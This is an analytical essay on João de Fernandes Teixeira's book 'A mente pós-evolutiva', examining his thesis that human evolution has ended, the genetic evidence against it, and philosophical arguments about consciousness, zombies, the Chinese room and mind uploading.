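# João de Fernandes Teixeira's "A mente pós-evolutiva": cyborgs, mind uploading and the posthuman mind

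## The book, its author and the problems it takes up

*A mente pós-evolutiva* ("The post-evolutionary mind") is a book of essays by the Brazilian philosopher João de Fernandes Teixeira, published by Vozes in Petrópolis in 2010. Teixeira argues that the human body and brain can evolve no further, which forces the species to join with machines. He then asks how such a world would change the old questions about mind, consciousness and knowledge, hence the subtitle, "the philosophy of mind in the universe of silicon".

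Other writers had already called this world posthuman or spoken of "neurodigital convergence". According to the semiotician Winfried Nöth's review of *A mente pós-evolutiva*, Teixeira prefers "post-evolutionary" because he considers the halt of bodily evolution to be its main feature. He calls the union with machines "parabiosis". Nöth objects to the title, arguing that machines go on evolving.

Nöth's two-page review is the source for the publication details, the order of the chapters, the text of the jacket and Teixeira's explanations of his two key words (from pages 11 and 12). Nöth names most of the chapters without retelling their arguments. Teixeira's other writings fill some of the gap, since he had worked on the same problems for decades. But an argument he makes in an interview of about 2008, or in an article of 2020, may not appear in the 2010 book.

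### The author

Teixeira took a first degree in philosophy at the University of São Paulo (USP) in 1977 and a master's in logic and philosophy of science at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) in 1982. These dates come from a biographical note in Eduardo Camargo's 2014 review of *O cérebro e o robô*, a later book by Teixeira. He then did a doctorate at the University of Essex in England. In 1998 he did postdoctoral work at Tufts University under Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who set out to explain consciousness in wholly natural terms. He taught at the Marília campus of São Paulo State University (UNESP) from 1982 to 1991, and in 1992 moved to the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar), where he became a full professor.

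Teixeira's first book, *O que é inteligência artificial* ("What is artificial intelligence"), came out in 1990 in a series of short introductions. By 2008 he had published his ninth, *Como ler a filosofia da mente*, billed as a sixty-minute introduction to the philosophy of mind. He told Ana Maria Guimarães Jorge, who interviewed him about that book, that he had been interested in one problem for more than twenty years, namely how mind, brain and consciousness are related. He wrote some of his books for teaching, some for the general public, and others to set out his own ideas. His later work includes *O pesadelo de Descartes* (Teixeira, 2018), a book on automation and the future of jobs.

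He also did much to establish the subject in Brazil. About two years before the interview he had opened a website, "Filosofia da Mente no Brasil", with material only in Portuguese, and it had drawn more than 6,000 visitors. He told Jorge bluntly that he had met resistance from Brazilian universities, which he thought had been short-sighted. He considered philosophy the worst case, with some professors "extremely dogmatic" and averse to anything new. He also complained that people had begun to equate cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by several disciplines, with neuroscience alone. He said the country was producing neuroscientists who, as a colleague of his put it, want to pick up thought with tweezers.

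Fagundes and Ferraz (2016), in *Discussões contemporâneas*, call Teixeira a pioneer of the philosophy of mind in Brazil. Machado and Santos Sobrinho (2016), in *Filosofia da mente, ciência cognitiva e o pós-humano*, call him one of the country's main references in the field. Both are sympathetic reviews of a volume that colleagues put together for his sixtieth birthday, and Machado wrote one of its chapters. Still, the volume's fifteen chapters by people who had worked or argued with him are some evidence for the reviewers' claims.

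### What the essays cover

The essays open with a short survey of the cognitive sciences, from behaviourism, which studied observable behaviour rather than what happens inside the head, through cognitive psychology, which treats thinking as information processing, to neuroscience. Three chapters titled "Ciborgues I, II, III" are at the centre of the book. A cyborg is a being that combines a living body with built-in technical parts, and Nöth lists chip implants, humanoid robots and "paramachines" that couple to the body among the book's themes. Later chapters cover qualia (the felt qualities of experience), "Mind, consciousness and life", "Philosophical zombies" and "Human language". According to Nöth, Teixeira's references range from Leibniz and Descartes through Nietzsche to present-day philosophy of mind.

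Without its three middle chapters, the book's table of contents could pass for that of an introduction to the field. This probably reflects its design, in which Teixeira sets the standing problems of his discipline in a world of cyborgs and asks which of them remain.

The jacket text, which Teixeira wrote himself, fits this reading. He writes that androids (robots in human form) and cyborgs will deeply affect philosophical ideas of knowledge and of science, the ordinary notion of the body, and how people understand the traits of human and artificial beings. He then asks what the human sciences will look like in that near future, whether the mind-brain problem will remain unsolved in a posthuman or post-evolutionary world, and how philosophy will coexist with science there. In asking whether the mind-brain problem will remain unsolved, he assumes that nobody has solved it so far.

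### The problems behind the chapters

The mind-brain problem is the question of how thoughts and feelings relate to the brain. Teixeira illustrates it with an example from a 2011 text, which Moraes (2018) retells in *Teoria do Ciborgue e o pós-humanismo*. Someone closes her eyes and imagines a yellow cow. If scientists could open her brain at that moment and examine it with every instrument they have, they would find no cow and nothing yellow. They would find grey matter, a mass of connected cells, which leaves the question of where the cow is.

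A dualist answers that the mind is something other than matter, but then has to explain how an immaterial mind could move a body at all. A reductionist replies that the thought of the cow is some activity of those cells, whether or not it looks like one. The difficulty with this reply is that a complete description of the cells seems to leave the cow out, and the reductionist has to explain why. Teixeira told Jorge that philosophers used to ask how matter could affect the mind but lately ask how a mental state, such as being annoyed, can change the body, a question he did not claim to be able to answer.

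His own position was a materialism without reduction, which he explained with an analogy to chess. The rules and strategies of chess do not reduce to the chemistry of the board and the pieces, but there would be no game without some material to represent them. On this view, the mind likewise depends on matter but is not identical to the particular matter it runs on.

This is close to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not by what they are made of. Functionalists of the 1970s liked to say that the mind is the software and the brain the hardware. Something with a quite different chemistry, such as a computer, could then have a mental life if it ran the right program. Without some such view, there is little reason to expect a mind in a "universe of silicon", or in anything but a living brain.

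Teixeira thought the old functionalism went too far. It implied that any device able to compute, perhaps even his own notebook computer, could in principle have a mind, and so it put too much weight on the software and too little on the brain. He also disagreed with neuroscientists who write as if only a brain like ours could think, which is like holding that birds can fly but aeroplanes cannot because aeroplanes are metal. He saw a new functionalism emerging from robotics and neuroscience, in which intelligent behaviour needs particular kinds of devices, but not only human brains qualify. He said this about two years before the book appeared, and it is a natural background for essays on cyborgs.

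Nöth briefly mentions a paradox in the book about the new visibility of what goes on in the "black box" of the human brain. Teixeira's interview with Jorge offers a way to explain it. Brain imaging had strengthened the view that each mental function has its own region of the brain, against the rival view that the whole brain takes part in every task. Teixeira said that the evidence favoured specialised regions for basic functions, while the question was open for higher ones. He added that some people expect this mapping to end in reduction, since a function with a known location is easier to equate with a group of neurons. But if two people think of yellow and the same region lights up in both, the scan does not show whether one person's yellow is more intense than the other's.

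The scan misses a quale (plural qualia) here, and Teixeira expected that imaging would never detect qualia. His example is a little weaker than he makes it, because a finer instrument might well find some difference in brain activity that goes with a difference in intensity. The harder case is two people whose brains are active in exactly the same way. No measurement of that activity seems able to settle whether they experience the same yellow, so this case, rather than his, makes qualia a problem of principle.

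Philosophical zombies are an extreme version of the same thought. A zombie is an imagined being that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experience. If it burns its hand on a stove, it shouts, pulls the hand away and complains for the rest of the day, but it never feels pain. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argues that such a being is logically possible. If he is right, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, which is a serious problem for materialism.

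Gustavo Leal Toledo, who wrote on zombies for the birthday volume, raises an objection. A zombie would also insist that it is conscious, so nobody can tell from outside whether another person is one. Worse, it is unclear how anyone could rule out being a zombie himself, since his zombie double would reason in the same words. Chalmers answers that consciousness is its own proof, so each person can be sure of his own, though not of anyone else's. As Machado and Santos Sobrinho summarise him, Toledo concludes that the zombie argument undermines itself, because it allows doubt about the qualia it was meant to defend. The question also has practical importance for a book about machines, because people might actually meet a robot that behaved just like a person and wonder whether it was conscious.

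A chapter called "Mind, consciousness and life" can hardly avoid the problem that people use "consciousness" in different senses. Teixeira pointed out to Jorge that some neuroscientists use it as a synonym for "mind", that Chalmers does not, and that others use it to mean self-consciousness. He doubted that anyone would reach agreement, so he thought people would find it hard to accept any theory of consciousness as final. He concluded, roughly, that we do not know exactly what we are talking about.

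Intentionality is the property a thought has of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. It is distinct from felt experience, though the two are easily confused. The standard example in the debate over machines is the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a book of rules. When slips with Chinese characters come in, he looks up which characters to send back. To people outside, his answers read like those of a fluent speaker, but he understands none of the characters. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so its "thoughts" are about nothing. Teixeira discusses the argument at length in *O cérebro e o robô*, according to Camargo, and does not treat it as unanswerable. Nöth lists no chapter on intentionality in the 2010 book, but anyone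 who wants to compare human language with a machine's output has to deal with it somewhere.

On the book's jacket, Teixeira asked whether the mind-brain problem will last. Ten years later, in *A Filosofia da Mente no Século XXI* (2020), he gave something like an answer. Artificial intelligence researchers had wanted to build thinking machines, and so to show how thought can arise from suitably organised matter, while neuroscientists had wanted to photograph consciousness. Teixeira wrote that neither project seemed to be heading for full success. He traced the problem to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and feelings, and held that nobody could eliminate this practice, even though it is contradictory. If so, the problem should last as long as people talk about minds in the ordinary way. It is unclear whether he already thought this in 2010.

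### Early reception

One early reviewer, Gustavo Dainezi, as quoted by Nöth, called the essays "a book with an enormous potential for rejection", but thought them worth reading even for people who vehemently deny that a posthuman condition is possible. Nöth fully agreed that the book was worth reading, but was less worried about rejection because talk of the posthuman was by then everywhere. In the editorial to the same issue of the journal *TECCOGS*, Nöth wrote that he had picked three books for review to complement the issue's theme, and that few recent works were more pertinent to it.

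Both reviews appeared in venues connected to Teixeira. Dainezi's text was on the website that Teixeira had founded, and *TECCOGS* belongs to a graduate programme at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo where Teixeira had been a guest professor. These favourable reviews are therefore weak evidence of how the book was received in the philosophy departments he had called dogmatic, where the rejection that Dainezi predicted would have been expected.

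## Why Teixeira says human evolution has ended

Teixeira claims that the end of bodily evolution forces the human species into parabiosis (*A mente pós-evolutiva*, page 12, quoted by Nöth). In biology, parabiosis is the joining of two living bodies. Teixeira uses the word for our association with "forms of dry life" (page 11), that is, machines.

The sentence contains no argument for the claim, but Teixeira gave reasons in three other texts. He explains them most fully in *Transhumanism, immortality and the question of longevity* (2020). The other two are his 2009 book *Inteligência artificial* and a 2011 article, "A caminho da parabiose" ("On the way to parabiosis"). Karasinski (2016) quotes both in *Da sociobiologia aos temes*, a master's dissertation on cyborgs.

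### The argument in steps

Assembled from all four texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection fitted the human body to hunting and gathering on the savannah, and our anatomy and physiology are the same as they were 100,000 years ago (2020). The brain has not evolved for 200,000 years (2009).
2. With farming and tools, this body came into conflict with civilization. It still stores glucose against shortages that no longer come, which leads to diabetes (2020).
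3. Civilization stands between people and their environment and prevents natural selection, so biological evolution has stalled (2020). The body and brain cannot go on evolving (2010).
4. Medicine lengthens lives, while a sedentary and increasingly virtual existence weakens bodies (2020).
5. Repairing the body will not be enough. To survive and compete, people will have to extend their physical and mental powers (2011, 2020), a task that evolution once performed slowly (2020).
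6. Machines can keep the heart pumping, the legs moving and the memory intact. Parabiosis is therefore an inevitable stage in the history of the species (2011).

Teixeira describes the heart, the legs and the memory chips in almost the same words in 2011 and 2020. The 2011 article came out only a year after the book, so steps 4 to 6 are probably close to what he had in mind when he wrote the book. Step 3 is less certain. In 2020 he gives civilization as the cause of the halt, and he may have arrived at that explanation after writing the book.

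The dates in steps 1 and 3 also conflict. If the brain stopped changing 200,000 years ago, civilization cannot have stopped it, because farming is only about 12,000 years old. For most of that time people were hunter-gatherers, fully subject to natural selection. If the brain stayed the same under those conditions, that might mean it suited the way people lived. It would not show that the brain is unable to change when people live differently.

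### Why he chose the word

In 2009 Teixeira wrote that artificial intelligence and genetic engineering together were leading us into the age of the posthuman. A year later he replaced "posthuman" and "neurodigital convergence" with "post-evolutionary", which refers to the halt of bodily evolution.

"Posthuman" and "neurodigital convergence" both describe an outcome, the first what comes after humans and the second the coming together of brains and digital devices. "Post-evolutionary" describes what Teixeira thinks drives the species towards that outcome, so the book's title already contains a causal claim. If that claim is wrong, he has little reason to prefer "post-evolutionary" to the other two terms.

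### What the union would produce

According to Karasinski, Teixeira's 2009 book described two ways people could mix with machines. In the first, surgeons implant chips and nanochips that expand the brain. The resulting cyborgs have more memory and intelligence than ordinary humans. Teixeira thought these improvements very important because the brain had not changed for so long.

In the second kind, a person's brain circuits become supercomputers. Teixeira suggested calling such a being "semi-human", since it would be only partly a person, and thought it would be good at high-risk tasks. He added that viruses or nanomachines could also create semi-humans by invading human brains. This is an odd match for the first kind, because a memory implant helps a brain that can no longer improve by itself, while an invasion by nanomachines is imposed on a person and solves no problem for him.

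The 2010 book sorts the beings differently, placing cyborgs on a scale from the organic to the inorganic (p. 63, also quoted by Karasinski). At one end is the android, by which Teixeira means a wholly organic being, such as a human with reprogrammed DNA, rather than a humanlike robot. At the other end is the robot, whose body and mind are both inorganic. Humans with prostheses and expanded brains come in between. Candiotto and Karasinski report in *Third generation replicators* that on the same page he compares the present human condition to the myth of the vampire, because people trying to escape death seek a union with the inorganic and become half-breeds.

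### Nöth's objection

Nöth calls "post-evolutionary" a contradiction in terms because the book's main theme is the association of humans with machines, and machines evolve too, at an ever faster pace. He argues that this is well recognised in technological culture, where people speak of "generations" and even "families" of computers, programs and networks. It is therefore anthropocentric to declare evolution over because the human body has stopped changing.

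Teixeira's second argument is that the present evolution of machines is nothing but the evolution of the human brain outside the skull. He takes this idea from the Brazilian semiotician Lucia Santaella but does not cite *Culturas e artes do pós-humano* (2003), the book in which she argues it.

The talk of "generations" proves little, because engineers design each generation of computers and the word does not show that one machine descends from another in any biological sense. The two arguments also conflict. Teixeira has indeed put humans too much at the centre if machines evolve in their own right, but if the evolution of machines is really the evolution of the human brain, Nöth has put humans at the centre too.

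Santaella's thesis is more careful than Nöth's use of it suggests. In *Inteligência contínua* (2021), she traces the growth of intelligence outside the body to cave paintings and early writing, which people used to store what a mortal brain would lose. Printing sped the process up. Photography, the phonograph, film, radio and television then extended sight and hearing, and computers extended thinking. She says intelligence grew outside the skull because physical and biological limits kept the brain from growing inside it. She concludes that humans are a species in uninterrupted evolution, though she warns against taking this for progress.

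So she and Teixeira start from nearly the same premise, that the brain has reached a limit and technology has taken over. He calls the result the end of evolution and she calls it a continuation, but they disagree mostly about how to use the word "evolution".

### Do machines really evolve?

The British writer Susan Blackmore offers a test for evolution, which Nöth's objection lacks. As Candiotto and Karasinski explain, she holds that evolution takes place wherever something copies information, the copies vary, and some survive better than others. Genes were the first such "replicators" on Earth. The second were memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for the songs, skills, habits and stories that people copy from one another. Blackmore argues that a third is now emerging, which she calls "temes", pieces of digital information that machines copy, vary and select.

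Her examples from 2009 were programs that recombine old texts into new ones and search engines that choose which pages a user sees. She said that humans still did most of the varying and selecting then. The third replicator will be fully independent of humans only once machines do all the copying, varying and selecting.

Blackmore sketches several possible futures for a planet with three replicators. In one, temes destroy all life. In another, only the genes survive and start again. In a third, humans merge with the machines and become cyborgs. Karasinski connects this last future with Teixeira's parabiosis, but he writes that Teixeira treats the cyborg as a possibility, while Blackmore treats it as a fallback the species needs to survive. This contrast is hard to maintain, since Karasinski also quotes the 2011 article, in which Teixeira calls parabiosis inevitable.

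Teixeira thinks people need machines because their own evolution has stopped, while Blackmore thinks they need them because a new and faster evolution has started. On her view, "post-evolutionary" would be the wrong name for the result. Her account is speculative, and Candiotto and Karasinski accept that it may still lack an empirical foundation. Blackmore, however, told Karasinski in 2015 that she was convinced it was more than a just-so story.

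### A reply on Teixeira's behalf

Teixeira could answer that none of this contradicts what he wrote, because his sentence is about the evolution of the human body and brain. Biologists use "evolution" to mean change over generations in how common genetic variants are in a population. New processors and libraries don't change anyone's genes, so on this reading the thesis still stands however fast machines develop.

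Some evidence suggests that he would also have accepted the wider sense. The last chapter of his 2015 book, *O cérebro e o robô*, deals with "biological AI", in which researchers grow neurons in the laboratory and connect them to machines. Teixeira's example is the British engineer Kevin Warwick, who linked neurons from rat foetuses to a small robot through microelectrodes. In Camargo's paraphrase, biological AI aims to take nature over and continue evolution by combining living beings and prostheses. If that is also Teixeira's view, he agreed with Nöth by 2015 that evolution continues by other means. But the wording is Camargo's, it may describe only what the researchers want, and it concerns a book written years after *A mente pós-evolutiva*.

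I think the reply successfully defends Teixeira's thesis, since he can consistently hold that biological evolution has ended and technical evolution has not. But "post-evolutionary" is then a misleading word for his title, because on this view one kind of evolution has replaced another.

### Has natural selection stopped?

The reply makes the thesis a biological claim, which genetic evidence can test. Teixeira cites no genetic evidence that civilization prevents natural selection.

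Selection requires that people differ in traits they inherit and that those differences affect how many descendants they leave. Civilization has greatly reduced the role of early death in selection, because almost every child in rich countries now survives to adulthood. But people still vary a good deal in how many children they have, and a genetic variant that affects this will become more or less common even if nobody dies young.

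Researchers can use ancient DNA to track natural selection since farming began. In *Genome-wide patterns of selection in 230 ancient Eurasians* (2015), Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared genomes from people who lived between 6500 and 300 BC with those of present-day Europeans. They looked for variants whose frequency had changed more than population mixing could explain, and found 12 regions of the genome with strong signs of selection. These regions included genes that affect milk digestion in adulthood, skin colour and immunity.

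In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Ali Akbari and colleagues used a much larger sample of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. They tested whether genetic variants had become steadily more or less common over time, and found 347 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 per cent probable. The variant behind blood type B, for example, rose from about 0 to 8 per cent in 6,000 years.

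One of their results bears on step 2 of Teixeira's argument. They combined many variants into a score that predicts body fat in people today, and this score fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. A tendency to store energy, useful in times of scarcity, seems to have become a disadvantage after farming began. So the savannah body that Teixeira describes has been changing in the respect he chose as his example. Such scores are less reliable for ancient people than for the living people they are derived from, and the study covers only one part of the world. But the result is difficult to reconcile with a physiology unchanged for 100,000 years.

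Most of that period came before modern medicine, so a defender of Teixeira could argue that evolution stopped only in the last century or two. Studies of living populations also count against this. In *Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, Sean Byars and colleagues (2010) used records of women in Framingham, Massachusetts, whom doctors had followed since 1948. They measured which traits were associated with having more children and how heritable those traits were. From this, they predicted that after ten generations women would, on average, be about two centimetres shorter, have their first child about five months earlier and reach menopause about ten months later than they would without selection.

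Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, using a genetic score that weakly predicts how long people stay in education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard units per decade. Selection continued even though Iceland in those years had modern medicine and a growing welfare state.

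### Stopped, or too slow to matter?

These studies refute the claim that evolution has stopped, but not the claim that it is too slow to matter, which they support in some ways. The two-centimetre change would take ten generations, or two to three centuries. In Iceland, schooling rose enormously while the genetic score for it fell, so the effect of social change far outweighed that of genetic change.

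Teixeira moves between claiming that human evolution has stopped and claiming that it has slowed. In 2010 he wrote that further evolution was impossible. In 2020 he wrote that civilization had made evolution stall and, in the next sentence, that civilization "increasingly retarded" it, which implies that it continues. His conclusion requires only the weaker claim. If people must keep up with their own technology or become obsolete, as Camargo reports him arguing in 2015, then a brain that changes over thousands of years helps them no more than one that does not change at all.

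The weaker claim, though, also applies to the distant past. Culture has changed faster than genes for as long as people have made clothes and tools. If that is enough for a post-evolutionary world, people have lived in one for many thousands of years, and Teixeira cannot present it as something that machines are about to bring.

The argument from old age, in steps 4 to 6, hardly depends on whether evolution has ended, in either version of that claim. Natural selection has little effect on what happens to people long after they have had children, so it would probably never have given ninety-year-olds strong hearts and good memories. They may well need pacemakers, and perhaps one day memory chips, but they would need them even if evolution had not slowed at all.

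It also does not follow that the species has to turn to machines. Teixeira rejects regenerative medicine, one biological alternative, because it only restores the body and does not extend its powers. This objection does not rule out changing human genes. The android on page 63 is a human with reprogrammed DNA, whose body keeps changing with no machine inside it. Karasinski reports that in the 2015 book Teixeira imagined adding tortoise genes for a longer life, elephant genes for a better memory and owl genes for night vision.

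## Whether a mind can be copied into a machine

Nöth lists "a future replication of the mind" among the themes of *A mente pós-evolutiva*, but does not report whether Teixeira thought it possible in 2010. Teixeira's detailed arguments come from other texts, mainly a 1997 article, the 2015 book *O cérebro e o robô* and the 2020 paper on transhumanism.

By the end of that period Teixeira firmly opposed the idea. In the introduction to his 2018 book, he called uploading a brain to the internet bizarre, "a scientific parody of disincarnation". Brazilian Spiritists use "desencarnação" for death, at which they believe the soul leaves the body. Teixeira seems to be accusing the transhumanists of repeating an old religious hope in technical language.

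### The case for uploading

Mind uploading is the proposal to transfer a person's mind to a computer by copying the brain's structure and activity. In 2020 Teixeira described the argument "radical transhumanists" make for it, naming the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. They argue that the body replaces all its cells every seven years while the person remains the same, so a person is not a particular set of cells. If one person can exist in different cells at different times, they argue, several versions of that person could exist in different places at the same time, one of them on the internet.

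According to Teixeira, Kurzweil expects complete uploads around 2100. But TechCentral's *The vain dream of electronic immortality* (2016) quotes him as promising them sooner, "in just over 30 years".

The premise about cells is false for the cells that matter most here. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and a cell's DNA preserves the level from the time when the cell formed. *Neocortical neurogenesis in humans is restricted to development* (2006), by Ratan Bhardwaj and colleagues, used this to date neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found that they were about as old as the people they came from. Most cortical neurons last a lifetime, though other parts of the brain may add some neurons in adulthood.

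Kurzweil could appeal to the replacement of molecules rather than cells. A neuron that lasts for eighty years still replaces most of its proteins within weeks or months, so people do survive a change of matter. But such replacement gives no reason to think that one person can be in two places at once. A body that renews itself remains one body, whereas copying can leave both an original and a copy. If the copy then learns Japanese and the original does not, they are two people, however alike they were on the first day.

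### Simulation and replication

Teixeira's first objection in 2020 is that simulating a brain does not replicate it. A simulation describes or imitates a process, while a replica has the same powers as the original. Uploading from a digital description might therefore create only "a huge virtual graveyard populated with holographs of humans". He adds that images have no life, and that life is the basis of intentionality and consciousness.

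John Searle illustrated the difference between a simulation and the real thing by pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a computer that simulates an addition really adds, and two people who play chess on a screen really play chess. So it matters whether a mind is more like a storm or a game. In his interview of about 2008, Teixeira compared the mind to chess, which needs some material but no particular material. On that analogy, a good enough simulation of a mind would be a mind.

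Defenders of uploading also want more than imitation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, however it produces them, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the trace of the memory or report that there was none.

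In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a virtual fly can walk realistically without a copy of a fly's brain. They connected its body to a simulation of the wiring of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Signals from the fly's body reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked much like a real one. Only the added network had learned anything, and Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's equally well.

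Teixeira's objection is right about models of this sort. It proves less against a true emulation, because the answer then depends on whether the right internal causes are enough for a mind.

Nobody is close to finding out whether a human mind can be copied into a machine. The largest complete wiring map so far, announced in September 2026 in Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see the connections measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons by 2025. A map of the whole brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. An emulation also needs more than wiring, and no one has yet recorded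 more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the startup Eon Systems has connected an emulation of a fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body that performs several behaviours. Such work can eventually show which details of a brain matter for behaviour, and whether a copy behaves as it does for the same reasons as the original. It cannot settle whether the copy feels anything or is the same person, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave both questions out.

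### Is life computable?

According to Camargo's review, Teixeira's 2015 book states the claim that consciousness rests on life in almost the same words, but as Searle's position, which Teixeira goes on to question. Searle used the Chinese room to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. He held that understanding requires intentional states, which require consciousness, and that neither can exist without a living brain.

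Teixeira responded by asking what life is. He agreed with Daniel Dennett that life is computable, because DNA is a code. He reasoned that it should then be possible to build a replica of the human brain, and asked why such a replica would lack intentional states. He acknowledged that Searle does not rule this out, and that Searle thinks only that we are very far from replicating living matter.

"Computable" can mean two things here. A process is computable in a weak sense if a computer can work out, at least roughly, what it will do, as with a storm. It is computable in a stronger sense if carrying out the computation is all there is to the process, as with addition. The point about DNA supports only the weak sense, because a computer can store a complete genome, but the stored genome does not grow, feed or repair itself.

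If Teixeira means "life is computable" in the weak sense, it is compatible with "consciousness rests on life", because a computer could predict everything a living brain does without being alive or conscious. But then Dennett's point does not answer Searle. In the strong sense, a program could be alive, so Dennett's point does answer Searle, but the upload would then have the life that Teixeira said in 2020 it must lack. He therefore cannot use the first statement against Searle and the second against Kurzweil. He may have changed his mind between the two statements.

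Teixeira also does not explain what life contributes to consciousness. Bacteria and grass are alive and, as far as anyone knows, not conscious, so life is not sufficient for consciousness, and he gives no argument that it is necessary. One possible argument is that a living thing must constantly maintain itself, so things can go well or badly for it, which is not true of a file. That would explain why feeling belongs to organisms, though a robot that had to maintain itself might meet the same condition.

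### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have a reply that does not depend on what life is. The best-known version comes from David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and is based on a principle he calls organisational invariance, which Teixeira (1997) explained in *A Teoria da Consciência de David Chalmers*. Under this principle, two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, so a silicon brain that kept the causal pattern of a human brain could have the same experiences.

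Chalmers argues for the principle with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so your behaviour never changes. If the silicon brain has no experience, your experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually. A sudden loss from so small a change is hard to believe. If your experience faded, at some stage you saw only a dull pink but sincerely insisted that you saw bright red, even though your reasoning was in perfect order. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience. He thinks it more reasonable to conclude that the experience stays.

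The argument is strong but not conclusive. It assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does, including its chemistry, and nobody yet knows what is relevant. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life could also accept that the patient's consciousness fades as chips replace his neurons. On that view, his reports stay the same because the chips keep his mouth moving as before, but the reports are no longer good evidence of what he feels.

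The reply also applies only partly to uploading, because in the thought experiment one brain keeps working throughout, whereas present mapping methods begin with a dead brain, which researchers cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Even if Chalmers is right that silicon can support experience, this kind of upload would be a new mind built from a map of a dead brain, and its relation to the dead person would still be in question.

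Chalmers is better known for arguing that zombies are logically possible, but he also thinks a functional copy of a brain would be conscious. The two views are compatible because he holds that, in the actual world, experience follows from functional organisation by natural law.

Teixeira doubted in 1997 that zombies made sense even as a possibility. In one example, he imagines that COG, a humanoid robot that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were then building, has lived among us for years and that everyone takes it for human. One day it slips in the bathroom, cracks its head on the bathtub and turns out to be full of wires and chips. Teixeira asks whether it would make sense to decide that COG had never had any thoughts or feelings.

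He also compares consciousness with health. Nobody can take away an organism's health while leaving all its organs and their interactions in perfect order, because health is nothing more than that. Perhaps consciousness, too, is a feature of the whole rather than something added to it.

In 2005 he pursued the matter in an article with Gustavo Leal-Toledo. One of their criticisms, which Leal-Toledo (2009) summarizes in *O paradoxo de Chalmers*, is that if zombies are possible, I could be one and not know it. He borrows a story from the logician Raymond Smullyan about a drug that destroys the mind but leaves the body working as before. Someone who took it unknowingly would notice nothing and carry on with his life. Leal-Toledo adds a teleporter that swaps a person with his zombie twin. Neither would notice the swap, so we could lose experience, supposedly the thing we know best, without detecting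 the loss.

None of this strictly commits Teixeira to the view that uploads would be conscious. He can reject zombies and still deny that silicon has experience, because a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person and an upload is not. The health comparison also allows this, since a file has no organs to be in good order. But COG has no living brain either. The intuition that it would be absurd to withdraw our judgement after discovering the chips applies just as well to an upload that talked and acted like a person. To defend his 2020 position, Teixeira needs a reason to resist that intuition, and "images have no life" does not provide one.

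### The Chinese room and the rat-neuron robot

The 2015 book contains another reply to Searle, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this view, words get their meaning from how people use them with one another, not from the mental states that accompany them. According to Camargo, Teixeira concludes that the man in the room could not produce meaningful symbols because his language would be private. The Chinese room would then be redundant as an argument about machines, though Teixeira doubts that an opponent of artificial intelligence would accept this.

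It is debatable whether the man's language is private, since Chinese speakers outside the room read his answers and write back. But if the reply works, the man lacks a place in a shared practice, such as using the words for tea to buy it, and having a living brain does not make up for that. An upload that took part in ordinary life through a body or a screen could then mean what it said, while a copy in storage could not.

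Kevin Warwick took a biological approach to the problem, using rat neurons growing in a dish to steer a robot. The robot's sensors sent the neurons signals about its surroundings. Teixeira imagines using the same method with human neurons to produce a robot with a brain just like ours in an artificial body. He asks whether such a robot would refute Searle once and for all, since it might keep the brain's causal powers and so generate meaning.

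A robot controlled by living neurons in a dish does not seem to refute Searle's argument. Searle holds that brains produce understanding and programs alone do not, and this robot would have a brain, so he could accept it as a thinking machine without changing his view. The case does count against the view that a mind needs a natural body or birth. It offers no help to a person who hopes to be uploaded, because the neurons would develop their own mind, if any, rather than continue someone else's.

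### Would the upload still be Bethany?

Teixeira's second argument in 2020 would apply even to a conscious upload. His example is Bethany, a teenager in the television series *Years and Years*, who wants to become transhuman by having devices implanted in her body and finally uploading her brain to the internet, so that she can live for ever. Teixeira argues that this is conceptually impossible because she would lose her self in the process.

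Teixeira begins with a thought experiment he credits to the English philosopher John Locke, in which someone exchanges all your memories for another person's while you sleep. He says Locke would hold that you lose your identity and get the other person's. Teixeira objects that you would not become the other person if you could not recognise the new memories as your own.

He then asks what makes a memory mine. Suppose Bethany's file contains a picture of her childhood home. Nothing in the picture makes it hers, since her sister could remember the same view. A note reading "this memory is Bethany's" doesn't help, because something would have to make the note hers, and a second note would have the same problem, and so on without end. Teixeira concludes that "being mine" cannot be part of any stored content. A robot could hold enormous amounts of information without having a self, and if Bethany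 became a file, "Bethany would no longer be Bethany".

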